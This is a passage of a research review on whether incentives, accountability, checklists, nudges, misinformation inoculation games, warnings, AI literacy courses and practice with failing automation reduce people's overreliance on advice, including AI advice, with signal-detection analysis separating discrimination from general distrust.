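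Money helped most on tasks where people could do better simply by trying harder. In a study by Libby and Lipe, participants saw a list of 28 checks that an accountant might look for in an audit. Those paid for each correct item later recalled 12.0 of them, compared with 9.8 for those paid a flat fee. When they only had to recognize the items on a new list, those paid per item scored 16.3 and those on a flat fee 15.8. Extra effort helps people search their memories but does little to help them recognize something.

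Camerer and Hogarth use the term "cognitive capital" for the knowledge and methods that a person brings to a task. Effort is a poor substitute for a method the person doesn't have. *Reducing the causal illusion* gives a recent example involving the belief that a treatment works when patients recover just as often without it. Financial incentives did not reduce this illusion, whether the researchers announced them at the start or just before participants gave their verdict.

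Trying harder can even make people less accurate. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people to predict which students had won honors. They gave participants a simple formula, told them it was right 70 percent of the time, and warned them that it was hard to beat. Participants with no money at stake generally used the formula and got 66 percent right. Those who earned ten cents a trial tended to abandon it and got 63 percent right. This small loss came from underreliance, because the money encouraged people to use their own judgment when the formula was more accurate.

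Formulas have outperformed experts in many fields. Across more than 100,000 American bail decisions, a rule based only on defendants' ages and past missed court dates predicted future missed dates more accurately than the judges' decisions did. Following a formula may be the best-supported structural remedy, but it improves decisions by having people defer to a calculation, which is awkward for anyone worried about overreliance.

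Motivation may be especially weak against advice, including an AI system's answers, because advice comes from outside. *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* distinguishes anchors that people come up with themselves from anchors that someone else supplies. People adjust away from their own starting number by thinking, so a bonus or a warning can make them adjust further. A number from outside brings to mind information that fits it, and extra effort may only bring up more of the same kind of information.

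Accountability, the expectation of having to justify a decision to someone, has equally mixed effects. Philip Tetlock told Beck (2017) that it "virtually always influences how people make decisions, but it's not always good". In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the conditions under which it reduces bias, has no effect on it or makes it worse. The main conditions are timing and what people know about their audience. People tend to look for objections in advance if they know before deciding that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose opinion they don't know. If they know the audience's opinion, it is easier to agree with it. If they have already committed to a decision, they tend to defend it.

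Accountability may make people more thorough without improving their decisions. In one experiment, groups received 16 facts about each applicant for a job at a home for young offenders and chose whom to hire. Groups that expected to write a letter explaining their choice considered more of the facts, and did so more consistently. But some of the facts, such as whether the applicant smoked, had little to do with the job. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) cites other experiments in which weak evidence distracted accountable people more.

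Organizations also have to choose whether to hold people accountable for their results or for the process they follow. Tetlock and Mellers, writing about intelligence agencies, describe drawbacks to both. Accountability for results punishes people for bad luck and invites cheating. When managers at the food company H. J. Heinz earned bonuses only if earnings rose, they produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments, at a cost to the company. Accountability for process can become a ritual, with analysts putting their energy into looking rigorous. In a ten-month forecasting tournament with more than a thousand participants, forecasters held accountable for their accuracy outperformed those held accountable for their method. The gap grew over time, but most professionals never get such a clear score for their work.

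### Forcing doctors to think again

Doctors already have strong motives to be right, and they answer to patients, colleagues and courts, yet they still make diagnostic errors.

In the early 2000s Pat Croskerry, a Canadian emergency physician, proposed cognitive forcing strategies, in which doctors learn to recognize situations that tend to mislead them, then deliberately stop and reason them through. For example, after finding one fracture, a doctor keeps looking for a second. This approach still relies on vigilance, because the doctor has to recognize the situation. Other researchers have since built the deliberate stop into checklists and software.

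Trials of teaching the strategies have had mixed results. According to *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine*, Jenkins found that mental health professionals made fewer errors in written cases of childhood bipolar disorder after learning about cognitive errors and how to avoid them. Sherbino found that training medical students in forcing strategies did not reduce their errors in computer-based cases. The wider research on health decisions is more encouraging. *Debiasing Health-Related Judgments and Decision Making* (2018) counts 60 of 87 interventions as at least partly successful, but only 13 of them were for health professionals.

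*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) tested a checklist called SLOW, named for its four prompts: whether the doctor was sure, what was lacking, what if the opposite were true, and what the worst case would be. Doctors and medical students worked through ten online cases, each designed to trigger a bias, and half of them had to complete the checklist after each case before they could go on. The checklist group got an average of 2.8 cases right and the other group got 3.1, a difference that chance could easily explain.

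SLOW also did not clearly make anyone slower. The checklist group took about 25 minutes in total and the other group about 23, a difference that could again be due to chance. O'Sullivan and Schofield suspected that some participants had clicked through the prompts. In separate interviews, doctors and students who thought aloud while using the tool generally liked it, and some reconsidered the problem, but users' approval does not prove that a check works.

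The trial was weak because only 76 of about 300 recruits gave usable answers. Still, its 95 percent confidence interval, from 0.94 fewer correct cases in ten to 0.45 more, excluded the gain of one case that the researchers had hoped for. Only one participant correctly answered a case that depended on how common something is to begin with, and a prompt to think again doesn't help people who don't know the rule they need.

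Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues (2021), in *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially*, tested the effect of prompting students to consider alternatives separately from the effect of giving them knowledge. Ninety medical students in Berlin diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath. One group got no help. Another had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. A third group did the same but also had a list of 17 possible diagnoses, which included the right one for half of their cases.

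| Help given | Correct diagnoses | Time per case | Confidence (10 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 2 min 59 s | 59 |
| Prompt to write down and rank diagnoses | 53% | 3 min 28 s | 65 |
| Prompt and a list with the right diagnosis | 75% | 3 min 52 s | 73 |
| Prompt and a list without it | 43% | 4 min 20 s | 68 |

The prompt alone made no clear difference. The list helped a great deal when it included the right diagnosis. When it didn't, students did slightly worse than those with no help, although this could be due to chance. They were also clearly more confident than the students with no help, even though the experimenters had told them the list might not include it.

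A list of diagnoses is a kind of advice, and these students had trouble telling when it left out the correct one. A list may still be worth having because, if the raw figures are right, it would raise overall accuracy as long as it included the correct diagnosis in more than about one case in five. A decent list for a common symptom should include it far more often than that.

### The surgical checklist

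A well-known procedural safeguard in medicine is the World Health Organization's 19-item surgical checklist. The surgical team stops before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room, and confirms details such as the patient's identity and the site of the operation.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports on the introduction of a surgical checklist at eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle and London to New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. The death rate within 30 days of surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and the complication rate fell from 11 to 7 percent. Hospitals around the world adopted the checklist, and some governments required it.

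*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before and after 101 hospitals adopted a checklist, with more than 100,000 procedures in each period. The death rate fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent, a difference that could be chance, and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 percent. At the earlier rate, about 700 patients would have died in each period. Nearly halving deaths, as at the eight hospitals, would have saved more than 300 of them, and the study would almost certainly have detected that.

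One explanation is that the original study overstated the checklist's benefit. Haynes and colleagues compared each hospital with its own past and had no comparison group without the checklist, so any other improvement during the study would have made the checklist look more effective. Their hospitals also started with twice Ontario's death rate, which may have left more deaths to prevent.

Another possible explanation is that Ontario's teams complied mainly on paper, ticking boxes for conversations that never happened. Hospitals reported almost perfect use of the checklist, but Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health found this hard to believe, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*. In *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, researchers observed operations directly and found that compliance fell short and varied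 between specialties.

But paper compliance probably isn't the whole explanation. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* points out that the eight hospitals improved even though their teams did not complete every item. It also describes a debate about whether the checklist itself or the accompanying change in culture saved lives there. Teamwork may improve more in a hospital that joins a study for that purpose than in one that is simply ordered to fill in a form. Three months may also have been too short for Ontario's teams to change their habits.

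The evidence for the culture explanation is also mixed. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved* reviews 25 studies, including some in which hospitals also trained their staff. In a British orthopedic department that used a training video and teaching sessions, the death rate went from 1.9 to 1.6 percent, which could be chance. In an American program with team training and coaching, it went from 0.9 to 1 percent, but wound infections after bowel surgery fell from 24 to 11.5 percent. Several of these studies were too small to detect a modest fall in deaths, and the drop in infections may be a chance result among many comparisons.

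*Adherence to the cardiac surgery checklist decreased mortality at a teaching hospital* links use of a checklist to fewer deaths after heart surgery. This fits the idea that actual use matters, but teams may skip steps in emergencies, when patients are already more likely to die. The Ontario researchers' follow-up article, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), is subtitled "Overpromised or Underdelivered?" The checklist was probably both. A government that requires it everywhere should not expect the results seen at the eight hospitals.

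### Nudges

A nudge changes how people encounter a choice without removing any options. Some have had large effects. In one savings program, employees agreed in advance to put part of their pay into a retirement account, and the amount they saved more than tripled. Defaults, such as automatic enrollment, work partly because people tend to leave things as they are and partly because they take the default as a recommendation.

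*The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) combined more than 200 studies and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. That would put nudges well ahead of debiasing courses, which average 0.26. But the paper also found signs of publication bias. Within months, *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias* (Maier et al., 2022) reanalyzed the data. Correcting for the bias reduced the average to 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14.

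These corrections depend on assumptions about unpublished results. An average over cafeteria layouts, tax letters and pension defaults also describes none of them well, and Maier and colleagues accepted that some nudges may work even if the average effect is close to zero. The average for debiasing courses has not been corrected in the same way, and doing so might shrink it too.

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) avoided the problem of missing results by including every trial, published or not, that two large American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for governments, had run. The 126 trials covered 23 million people. On average, the nudges raised the share of people who did what the government wanted by 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 points in nudge trials from academic journals. The paper attributed about 70 percent of the gap to selective publication, made worse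 by small samples, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges themselves. The government trials mostly changed letters and messages, and rarely changed a default.

Nudges work on average, but their effect is small. A reworded letter that changes the behavior of 14 people in 1,000 is worthwhile if the government was going to send a letter anyway, but an effect that small is much too weak to be the only protection against a dangerous error.

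Nudges, as Fasolo and colleagues define them, require the designer to identify the less biased option in advance and make it easier to choose. A pension planner can do that, because most employees save too little. The designer of an advice tool doesn't know which answers are wrong, and would correct them if he did. Setting the default to "accept" or "reject" can therefore make users more or less trusting overall, but it can't help them tell a wrong answer from a right one.

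### When a check becomes a formality

Nobody has directly tested which features make a procedure work, so any answer has to come from comparing quite different studies. The clearest pattern is that the successful procedures gave people something new to think about. Lord and colleagues' participants had to imagine a reversed result, and the Berlin students could see a diagnosis they might have forgotten. An appeal to be unbiased, or a box that reads "Sure?", adds nothing to what the person already has in mind. The new material also has to be good, since a bad list took up more of the students' time than a good one.

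Timing also seems to matter. Accountability helps when people expect it before they decide, but if they learn of it only afterwards, they mostly make excuses. The SLOW checklist appeared after each case, and O'Sullivan and Schofield noticed in the interviews that people rarely changed their minds once they had answered. An early intervention is not enough on its own, since the Berlin prompt applied throughout the diagnosis and had little effect.

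Some steps are also easier to fake than others. People can tick a box without thinking, but a written reason against their own decision takes more work to invent, and a colleague can see if it is nonsense. People will still learn stock phrases if they have to write hundreds of reasons, and rewarding completed forms encourages them to fill in the forms without thinking. Direct observation, as in Colorado, is a better test than completed forms of whether people are doing the check, and counting the errors it catches would be better still.

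## General distrust and the ability to tell good advice from bad

Even a count of the errors caught can mislead, because a person who has become more skeptical may be better at spotting wrong advice or may simply reject more advice, whether right or wrong. The motor racing case in Paris could not distinguish between these explanations, because every student should have withdrawn.

### Measuring the two separately

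In the early 1950s, psychologists and statisticians developed signal detection theory, which offers a way to separate general distrust from the ability to tell good advice from bad. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, illustrates it with memory for faces. One person correctly classifies 84 percent of the faces she has seen before and 84 percent of the new ones. Another recognizes 98 percent of the old faces but also claims to recognize half of the new ones, an average of 74 percent correct. According to the theory, both memories are equally good, and the second person's average is lower because that person answers yes more readily.

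With AI advice, the user is trying to detect wrong answers. The theory assumes that every answer looks suspicious to some degree. Wrong answers look more suspicious on average, but the two kinds overlap, since some wrong answers look fine and some right ones look odd. The user rejects any answer that looks more suspicious than a certain level, the rejection threshold. If H is the share of wrong advice that the user rejects and F is the share of right advice that the user rejects, then:

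- discrimination is d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- the threshold is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A user who rejects right and wrong advice equally often has a d′ of zero. A high c means the user rejects advice only when it looks very suspicious, and c falls as the user becomes more distrustful.

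Suppose an AI is wrong 10 percent of the time on questions with two possible answers. The first two columns below show a user before and after a warning about AI errors. The third shows what would have happened if training had doubled the user's discrimination and left the threshold unchanged.

| | Before | After the warning | After the training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice rejected (H) | 30% | 50% | 44% |
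| Right advice rejected (F) | 10% | 23% | 5% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 1.5 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Final answers right | 84% | 74% | 90% |

The warning hardly improves the user's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Nearly all of its effect comes from lowering the threshold for rejecting an answer, so counting only the errors caught makes it look more successful than it is. In 100 decisions, the user catches two more errors but rejects about 12 more right answers. That would still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer did at least six times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which is plausible for drug doses. If both mistakes are equally bad, the warning helps only when the AI is wrong more than about 39 percent of the time. With an AI that is right 99 times in 100, the warning lowers accuracy by about 13 percentage points instead of 10.

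The third column is sobering too. Even with twice the discrimination, this user only draws level with someone who accepts everything.

### A vaccine against false news

The best-studied training in skepticism deals with false news, not AI. It draws on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire developed in the 1960s. He proposed that people who have seen a weak version of an argument, along with its refutation, are better able to resist the full version, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a virus.

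Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019), in *Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation*, applied this idea to the techniques of deception. In their online game, Bad News, the player runs a fake news business for about 15 minutes and tries to gain followers without losing credibility. The player learns six techniques, including impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories. They hoped that knowing the techniques would protect people against false stories of all kinds.

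About 14,000 players rated the reliability of five news items before and after the game. Ratings of the three false items fell by at least 0.30 standard deviations, while ratings of the two true ones fell by at most 0.04. Players seemed to have become better at telling false news from true. More than a million people have played the game, and Boston Review quotes headlines in CNN and *Scientific American* about a "vaccine" against misinformation. The British government, the World Health Organization and the United Nations supported a shorter game about COVID-19, called Go Viral!

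A later trial, *Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020), added a comparison group that played Tetris. Participants rated 18 false tweets and only three true ones, and the paper left out the ratings of the true ones. With so many false items, people can score higher just by becoming more distrustful. On those 21 tweets, the user in the worked example would go from 39 percent correct before the warning to 54 percent after it, without getting any better at telling true from false.

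### The reanalysis

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, went back to the raw data from five papers on the two games. Their measure of discrimination makes fewer assumptions than d′. It is roughly the chance that a person finds a random true item more believable than a random false one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Their measure of distrust runs from −1, for someone who calls everything true, to 1, for someone who calls everything false. These are some of their results, with an asterisk where chance is an unlikely explanation for the change:

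| Group | People | Discrimination, before and after | Distrust, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad News, original survey | 13,564 | 0.88 → 0.91* | −0.09 → 0.04* |
| Bad News, trial against Tetris | 96 | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.07 → 0.24* |
| Tetris, same trial | 102 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| Go Viral!, controlled trial | 151 | 0.86 → 0.89* | 0.05 → 0.21* |
| Comparison group, same trial | 235 | 0.84 → 0.86* | 0.08 → 0.11 |

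The games clearly made people more distrustful, with little sign of any other effect. Go Viral! players became slightly better at telling true from false, but so did the comparison group. In the original survey, the two true items were major news events that hardly anyone doubted. Players who had grown suspicious of news in general would still believe them, so their distrust could be mistaken for a better ability to tell true from false.

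Modirrousta-Galian and Higham point out that a shift in such scores does not necessarily mean that people's threshold changed. People may have lowered their standard for rejecting an item, or every item may have begun to look more suspicious to them. Either way, they are more likely to reject true stories.

*Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) soon added similar independent evidence. It reports four attempts by student teams in Canada to repeat the Tetris trial with more true tweets. Among the 180 students who played Bad News, belief in false tweets fell by 0.58 standard deviations and belief in true tweets by 0.51, and the students' ability to tell the two apart did not improve.

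One study had seemed to be a clear exception. In Iyengar and colleagues' experiment with 1,002 Indian adults, discrimination rose by 0.45 standard deviations after the game. But everyone saw the same two sets of headlines in the same order, one before the game and one after, and the second set may have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*, repeated the test with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for half of them. They found no clear change in discrimination or distrust. Easier headlines can't fully explain the earlier result, though, because discrimination didn't improve even among the participants who saw the headlines in the original order. Each test also had only two true headlines, so one odd item could distort the result.

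### The replies

In response to the criticism, the game's creators and other researchers tested a remedy in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024). After the game, players rated more headlines, named the technique they thought each one used, and then learned whether they were right. A week later, they were better at recognizing both false and true news than people who had only played the game. When the team built versions of this exercise into the online games, most of the gain came from recognizing true news.

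This fits the older debiasing research, where practice with personal feedback did more than explanation. But Seabrooke and colleagues list improvements in discrimination of only 0.06 to 0.19 standard deviations for the three online tests with Bad News, and call them negligible.

Researchers have since pooled the experiments in several ways and reached opposite conclusions:

- Lu et al. (2023), in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, combined 42 studies and found better discernment. Only 12 of the studies measured how well people told credible from false information, and 35 tested people immediately. Seabrooke and colleagues add that, in the studies covered by both Lu's analysis and the 2023 reanalysis, inoculation mostly lowered belief in real news.
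- Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos improved discrimination, and people did not become more distrustful overall. Van der Linden is one of the authors.
- *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint, covers 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. Inoculation and media literacy lessons made people readier to call things false but no better at telling true from false. Paying people for accuracy improved discrimination and left the threshold alone.

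The large totals are misleading, at least for the preprint, because its finding that inoculation doesn't help rests on far fewer people. Its supplement shows that only 729 people in the main analysis had received inoculation. The extended analysis had 2,711, plus another 1,466 who also received feedback.

Simchon and colleagues' analysis has a different weakness, which is that all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, a newsletter on the dispute, points out that if the experiments shared a flaw, such as false stories that were unrealistically easy to recognize, adding more of them would not remove it. He also cites an independent study by Hoes and colleagues (2024), in which people became more skeptical but no better at telling true information from false. Still, he praises the analysis for its open data and advance registration,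 and says it moved him back toward thinking inoculation works.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. In the 2023 reanalysis, most groups that played Bad News did slightly better at telling true from false afterwards, though usually by too little to rule out chance. A small real gain could go undetected in a trial of 50 or 100 people but show up clearly when results from thousands are pooled. The findings on whether distrust also rises are harder to reconcile, and the choice of headlines probably matters a great deal. Pfänder and Altay, who are pooling such experiments themselves, write in *Belief in and interventions against misinformation* (2025) that it is not yet clear whether these lessons make people more discriminating or just more skeptical.

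Someone designing a course on AI errors can most safely assume that teaching people the signs of falsehood will make them somewhat more distrustful and, at best, slightly better at telling true from false. A plain warning may not improve their judgment at all. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham cite an experiment by Clayton and colleagues in which a general warning about misleading information on social media lowered belief in true headlines as well as false ones. Some second opinions have also made people reject more right advice along with the wrong.

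### Signs that don't separate true from false

Seabrooke and colleagues suggest three reasons why the game may do so little to help people tell true news from false. It teaches the signs of false news but hardly mentions the signs of true news, and readers need both. Some of the signs it teaches are also unreliable. Respected newspapers publish polarizing stories too, so a reader who has learned to distrust polarizing language will reject some good reporting. Finally, people already do fairly well by intuition, and explicit rules may not improve on that.

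A course on AI faces the same difficulty. If it teaches that wrong answers sound confident, students will distrust confident answers, most of which are right. A warning sign is useful only if it is more common in wrong answers than in right ones, and it must be much more common when wrong answers are rare.

Practice may work better than rules, but only when fakes differ noticeably from the real thing. In *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment*, Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023) gave people practice sorting true and fake headlines, with feedback. Neither this practice nor the game Bad News clearly improved people's ability to tell the two apart. Yet Seabrooke and colleagues report that the same kind of practice made people markedly better at telling real images from AI-generated ones. A false headline can look exactly like a true one, without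 the visible flaws an image may contain. Wrong answers from a chatbot are probably more like the headlines, especially on subjects the user knows little about.

### The vigilance people already have

All of this training assumes that people start out too trusting. Dan Sperber and colleagues disputed that on evolutionary grounds in *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010). People learn most of what they know from others, who may be mistaken or have reasons to lie. They argued that if listeners were easy to fool, speakers would exploit them, listeners would do better to stop paying attention, and communication would break down. Since it has not, people must have ways of checking what others tell them.

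People can be vigilant in this sense without being distrustful. Pedestrians on a busy pavement trust strangers not to walk into them, but they still watch a little and step aside when someone isn't looking. Similarly, vigilant listeners accept most of what they hear and look more closely when something seems wrong. In the terms used above, they have good discrimination and a high rejection threshold.

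Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, extends this argument in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He contends that people are more stubborn than gullible, and that propaganda and advertising mostly fail unless they tell people what they already want to believe. In experiments on advice, people who see someone else's estimate usually move less than halfway toward it, though averaging the two estimates would often be more accurate. Petersen (2023) similarly argues in *Empowering Audiences* that misinformation often has little effect because people's attitudes are part of larger worldviews that are hard to change.

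Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 papers with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by 1.12 standard deviations, which is a large difference. They also doubted true stories more often than they believed false ones. If the same were true of AI advice, general warnings would push people further toward the mistake they already make more often.

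But this may not hold for AI advice. People have reason to question a headline from an unknown source, and the experimenters asked them to judge whether it was true. Someone who consults an AI system has usually already decided that it is worth consulting. The students in Skitka's flight simulator underrated their automated aid, as Mercier would predict, but still followed most of its wrong directives.

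### Which cues a user can read in an AI system

According to Sperber and colleagues, people judge the source of a message by its competence and benevolence, and the message by whether it is consistent with itself and with what they already know. They also remember who has been right before. These cues developed for dealing with other people. Nobody has shown that they work equally well on AI systems, and there are reasons to expect problems with each.

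**Competence** is easiest to fake. A person who explains tax law fluently and cites the relevant rule has usually studied it, because sounding like an expert takes nearly as much work as becoming one. A language model can produce fluent prose and precise references whether or not its facts are right. Stafford reports that when the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union tested AI assistants on the news in 2025, 31 percent of the answers had serious problems with their sources. Newer systems may do better, but a reader still has to open a reference to find out whether it supports the answer.

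Judging a speaker's **benevolence** helps people catch liars. A car buyer gives less weight to the seller's praise because the seller gains from it. Most AI errors are not lies told for gain, so a user who looks for a motive will miss them. The company behind the system has interests, such as keeping its customers, but the user can't tell from a particular answer whether those interests influenced it. That influence is a greater concern with systems built to persuade.

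**Consistency** is the most useful of the four for catching a particular error. A user may notice that a total doesn't match the figures above it, or that the AI has placed a familiar town in the wrong country. But people tend to ask for advice on subjects they know least about, so they have little to compare it with. Judging advice by one's existing beliefs also means rejecting correct answers that are surprising. *Susceptibility to misinformation as a signal detection problem* (Gawronski, Ng and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a third factor beside discrimination and the threshold. It is called myside bias, the tendency to accept what fits one's own views more readily than what doesn't. Users may scrutinize a wrong answer least when it tells them what they hoped to hear.

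Users can build a track record for an AI only if they find out whether its advice was right, and often they don't. A user may learn that a restaurant tip was bad the same evening but not notice a mistaken legal clause for years. Developers also replace their models frequently, so part of the record comes from a model the user no longer has.

An accurate record of an AI's performance mainly helps a user decide how much to trust it overall. A user who knows that the AI is right 90 times in 100 still doesn't know which ten answers to reject. The record can help the user tell good answers from bad only if the errors follow a pattern that the user has learned, for example that the AI is good at grammar but bad at local bus times. As the AI improves, the user has fewer errors to learn from, and the record becomes a good reason to stop checking.

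## Warnings, AI literacy courses and incentives for AI users

Users who seldom find out whether an AI system was right can't learn caution from experience, so companies, teachers and employers try to encourage it. The simplest measure is an on-screen warning. More demanding ones include courses, practice with a system that makes mistakes, and bonuses for accurate work or penalties for errors. All of these measures leave users to decide which answers to doubt.

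### A line of text on the screen

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested a common warning on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three cases and chose between two diagnoses for each. Students then received feedback, under ChatGPT's name, that disagreed with their choice and explained why the other diagnosis was correct. They could then switch. One group also saw a prominent notice: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info."

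Students switched in 15.3 percent of cases without the notice and in 15.9 percent with it. The odds of switching were 1.09 times as high with the notice (95 percent confidence interval 0.46 to 2.59), so the result is compatible with the notice halving the odds or doubling them.

The evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers had written every case to fit both diagnoses, so it was unclear whether students who switched were overrelying or whether those who refused were right. The students also gave ChatGPT's advice little weight to begin with. Psychologists measure the weight people give to advice on a scale from 0 (ignoring it) to 1 (adopting it completely). These students averaged 0.15, half the average of 0.30 in earlier research on advice. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility was already so low that another warning could hardly reduce it.

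So the trial provides little evidence about people who accept whatever the chatbot tells them. The notice may have made some students think. Among students who kept their first diagnosis, 60 percent of those who were warned explained why they disagreed with ChatGPT, compared with 51 percent of those who weren't, though this difference could be due to chance.

Other medical students have been easier to mislead. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, gave 111 beginners AI explanations of medical cases. Misleading explanations made their diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. A warning could help students like these more.

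*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) is a wider review of experiments in which people used AI for tasks such as choosing a car or finding medical information. General warnings were among the easiest measures for an organization to adopt, but they had the weakest and most mixed effects.

The review distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. Most of the experiments measured only reliance. A warning may raise doubt and have no further effect if the user agrees that chatbots make mistakes but has no time to check the answer. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues describe, an intervention that drew attention to sources made people more skeptical of AI in general, but did not significantly reduce the influence of the AI-generated falsehoods they read.

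More specific information looks more promising. In another experiment from the review, people who were told where an AI system tended to fail became better at finding its errors and relied on it more appropriately in three kinds of task. Unlike a general warning, this information gives people a reason to doubt some answers more than others.

But somebody has to find the weak spots first and update the list whenever the developer changes the model. Blanchard and colleagues also caution that the evidence for this approach is still limited.

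### AI literacy courses

A course is long enough to explain where AI systems fail and let people practice looking for errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al.) tested doctors who had completed 20 hours of such a course, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically.

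The trial took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, with 44 physicians. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, as well as conventional sources. Half of the physicians got the model's recommendations unaltered, while the other half got recommendations in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases. According to a summary by NEJM Clinician, about 70 percent of the participants chose to consult ChatGPT.

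Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them. The group given unaltered advice averaged 84.9 percent, and the group given advice with planted errors averaged 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 8.3 to 19.7. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases in the group with unaltered advice and in 76.1 percent in the other group.

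These averages include the three cases without errors. If both groups did equally well on those three, the second group's leading diagnosis was correct in about 62 percent of the cases with planted errors.

The trial can't show whether AI literacy courses work, because every participant had taken one. *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration on Find Trial, lists the training as a condition of entry. The trained physicians lost 14 points, but physicians without the course might have lost the same amount or many more, such as 30.

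The comparison also doesn't separate the harm of wrong advice from the loss of correct advice. Physicians in the first group had correct advice on all six cases, so a physician in the second group who spotted and ignored every planted error would still have had less help and might have scored lower for that reason. Some of the 14-point difference may therefore reflect missing help. A third group without any AI would have separated the two effects. The most likely interpretation is still that doctors remain susceptible to wrong advice after 20 hours of training, but the size of the effect is uncertain. In a later study, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, the same team gave 72 trained physicians a nudge during the task.

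Ayre, Taba and colleagues compared taught and untaught users in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*. They recruited Australian adults who had used ChatGPT and had no university education. One group watched a short animation about asking ChatGPT health questions, another saw a set of images on the subject, and a third saw neither. The 592 people in the analysis then rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT various health questions, on a scale up to five.

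For higher-risk questions, the untaught group averaged 3.12, the group with the images 2.69 and the group with the animation 2.42. For lower-risk questions, the lesson made no difference. So this short lesson had a good result, making people wary of ChatGPT where a mistake would do the most harm. Many players of the false news games, by contrast, became wary of news in general.

However, ChatGPT can be right about a risky question and wrong about a safer one. It may answer a question about chest pain correctly and one about a mild rash incorrectly. The lesson could help people decide when to ask a doctor instead, but it did not test how they would respond to a convincing wrong answer. The ratings also measured intentions rather than behavior. People who avoid ChatGPT may also turn to a worse source.

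To test whether a course improves judgment, a study would need to include both untrained users, as Ayre and colleagues did, and wrong advice, as Qazi and colleagues did.

### Practice with a machine that fails

People may remember a system's failures better than lessons about those failures. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared the two in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008). Engineering students ran a spacecraft's simulated life support system. An automated aid alerted them when something broke, identified the fault and proposed a repair. The students could check whether it was right by looking up tank levels, gas flows and other readings.

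Every student heard during training that the aid might fail and that they should check it. For half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten practice faults, and the experimenters gave these students feedback to make sure they noticed.

The test lasted 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard about failures, 80 percent missed it too, compared with 18 percent of those who had seen failures in training. When the aid missed another fault a little later, 22 percent of the first group and 18 percent of the second also missed it, so the first group had apparently learned from one real failure what they had not learned from the warning.

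At the end of the test, the aid failed in a different way, raising the alarm but naming the wrong fault. About 74 percent of the students followed the wrong diagnosis, and those who had practiced with failures did so about as often as the others. They had learned only to watch for missed alarms. In an earlier experiment by Manzey's group, practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them watch the system more closely while the aid was silent.

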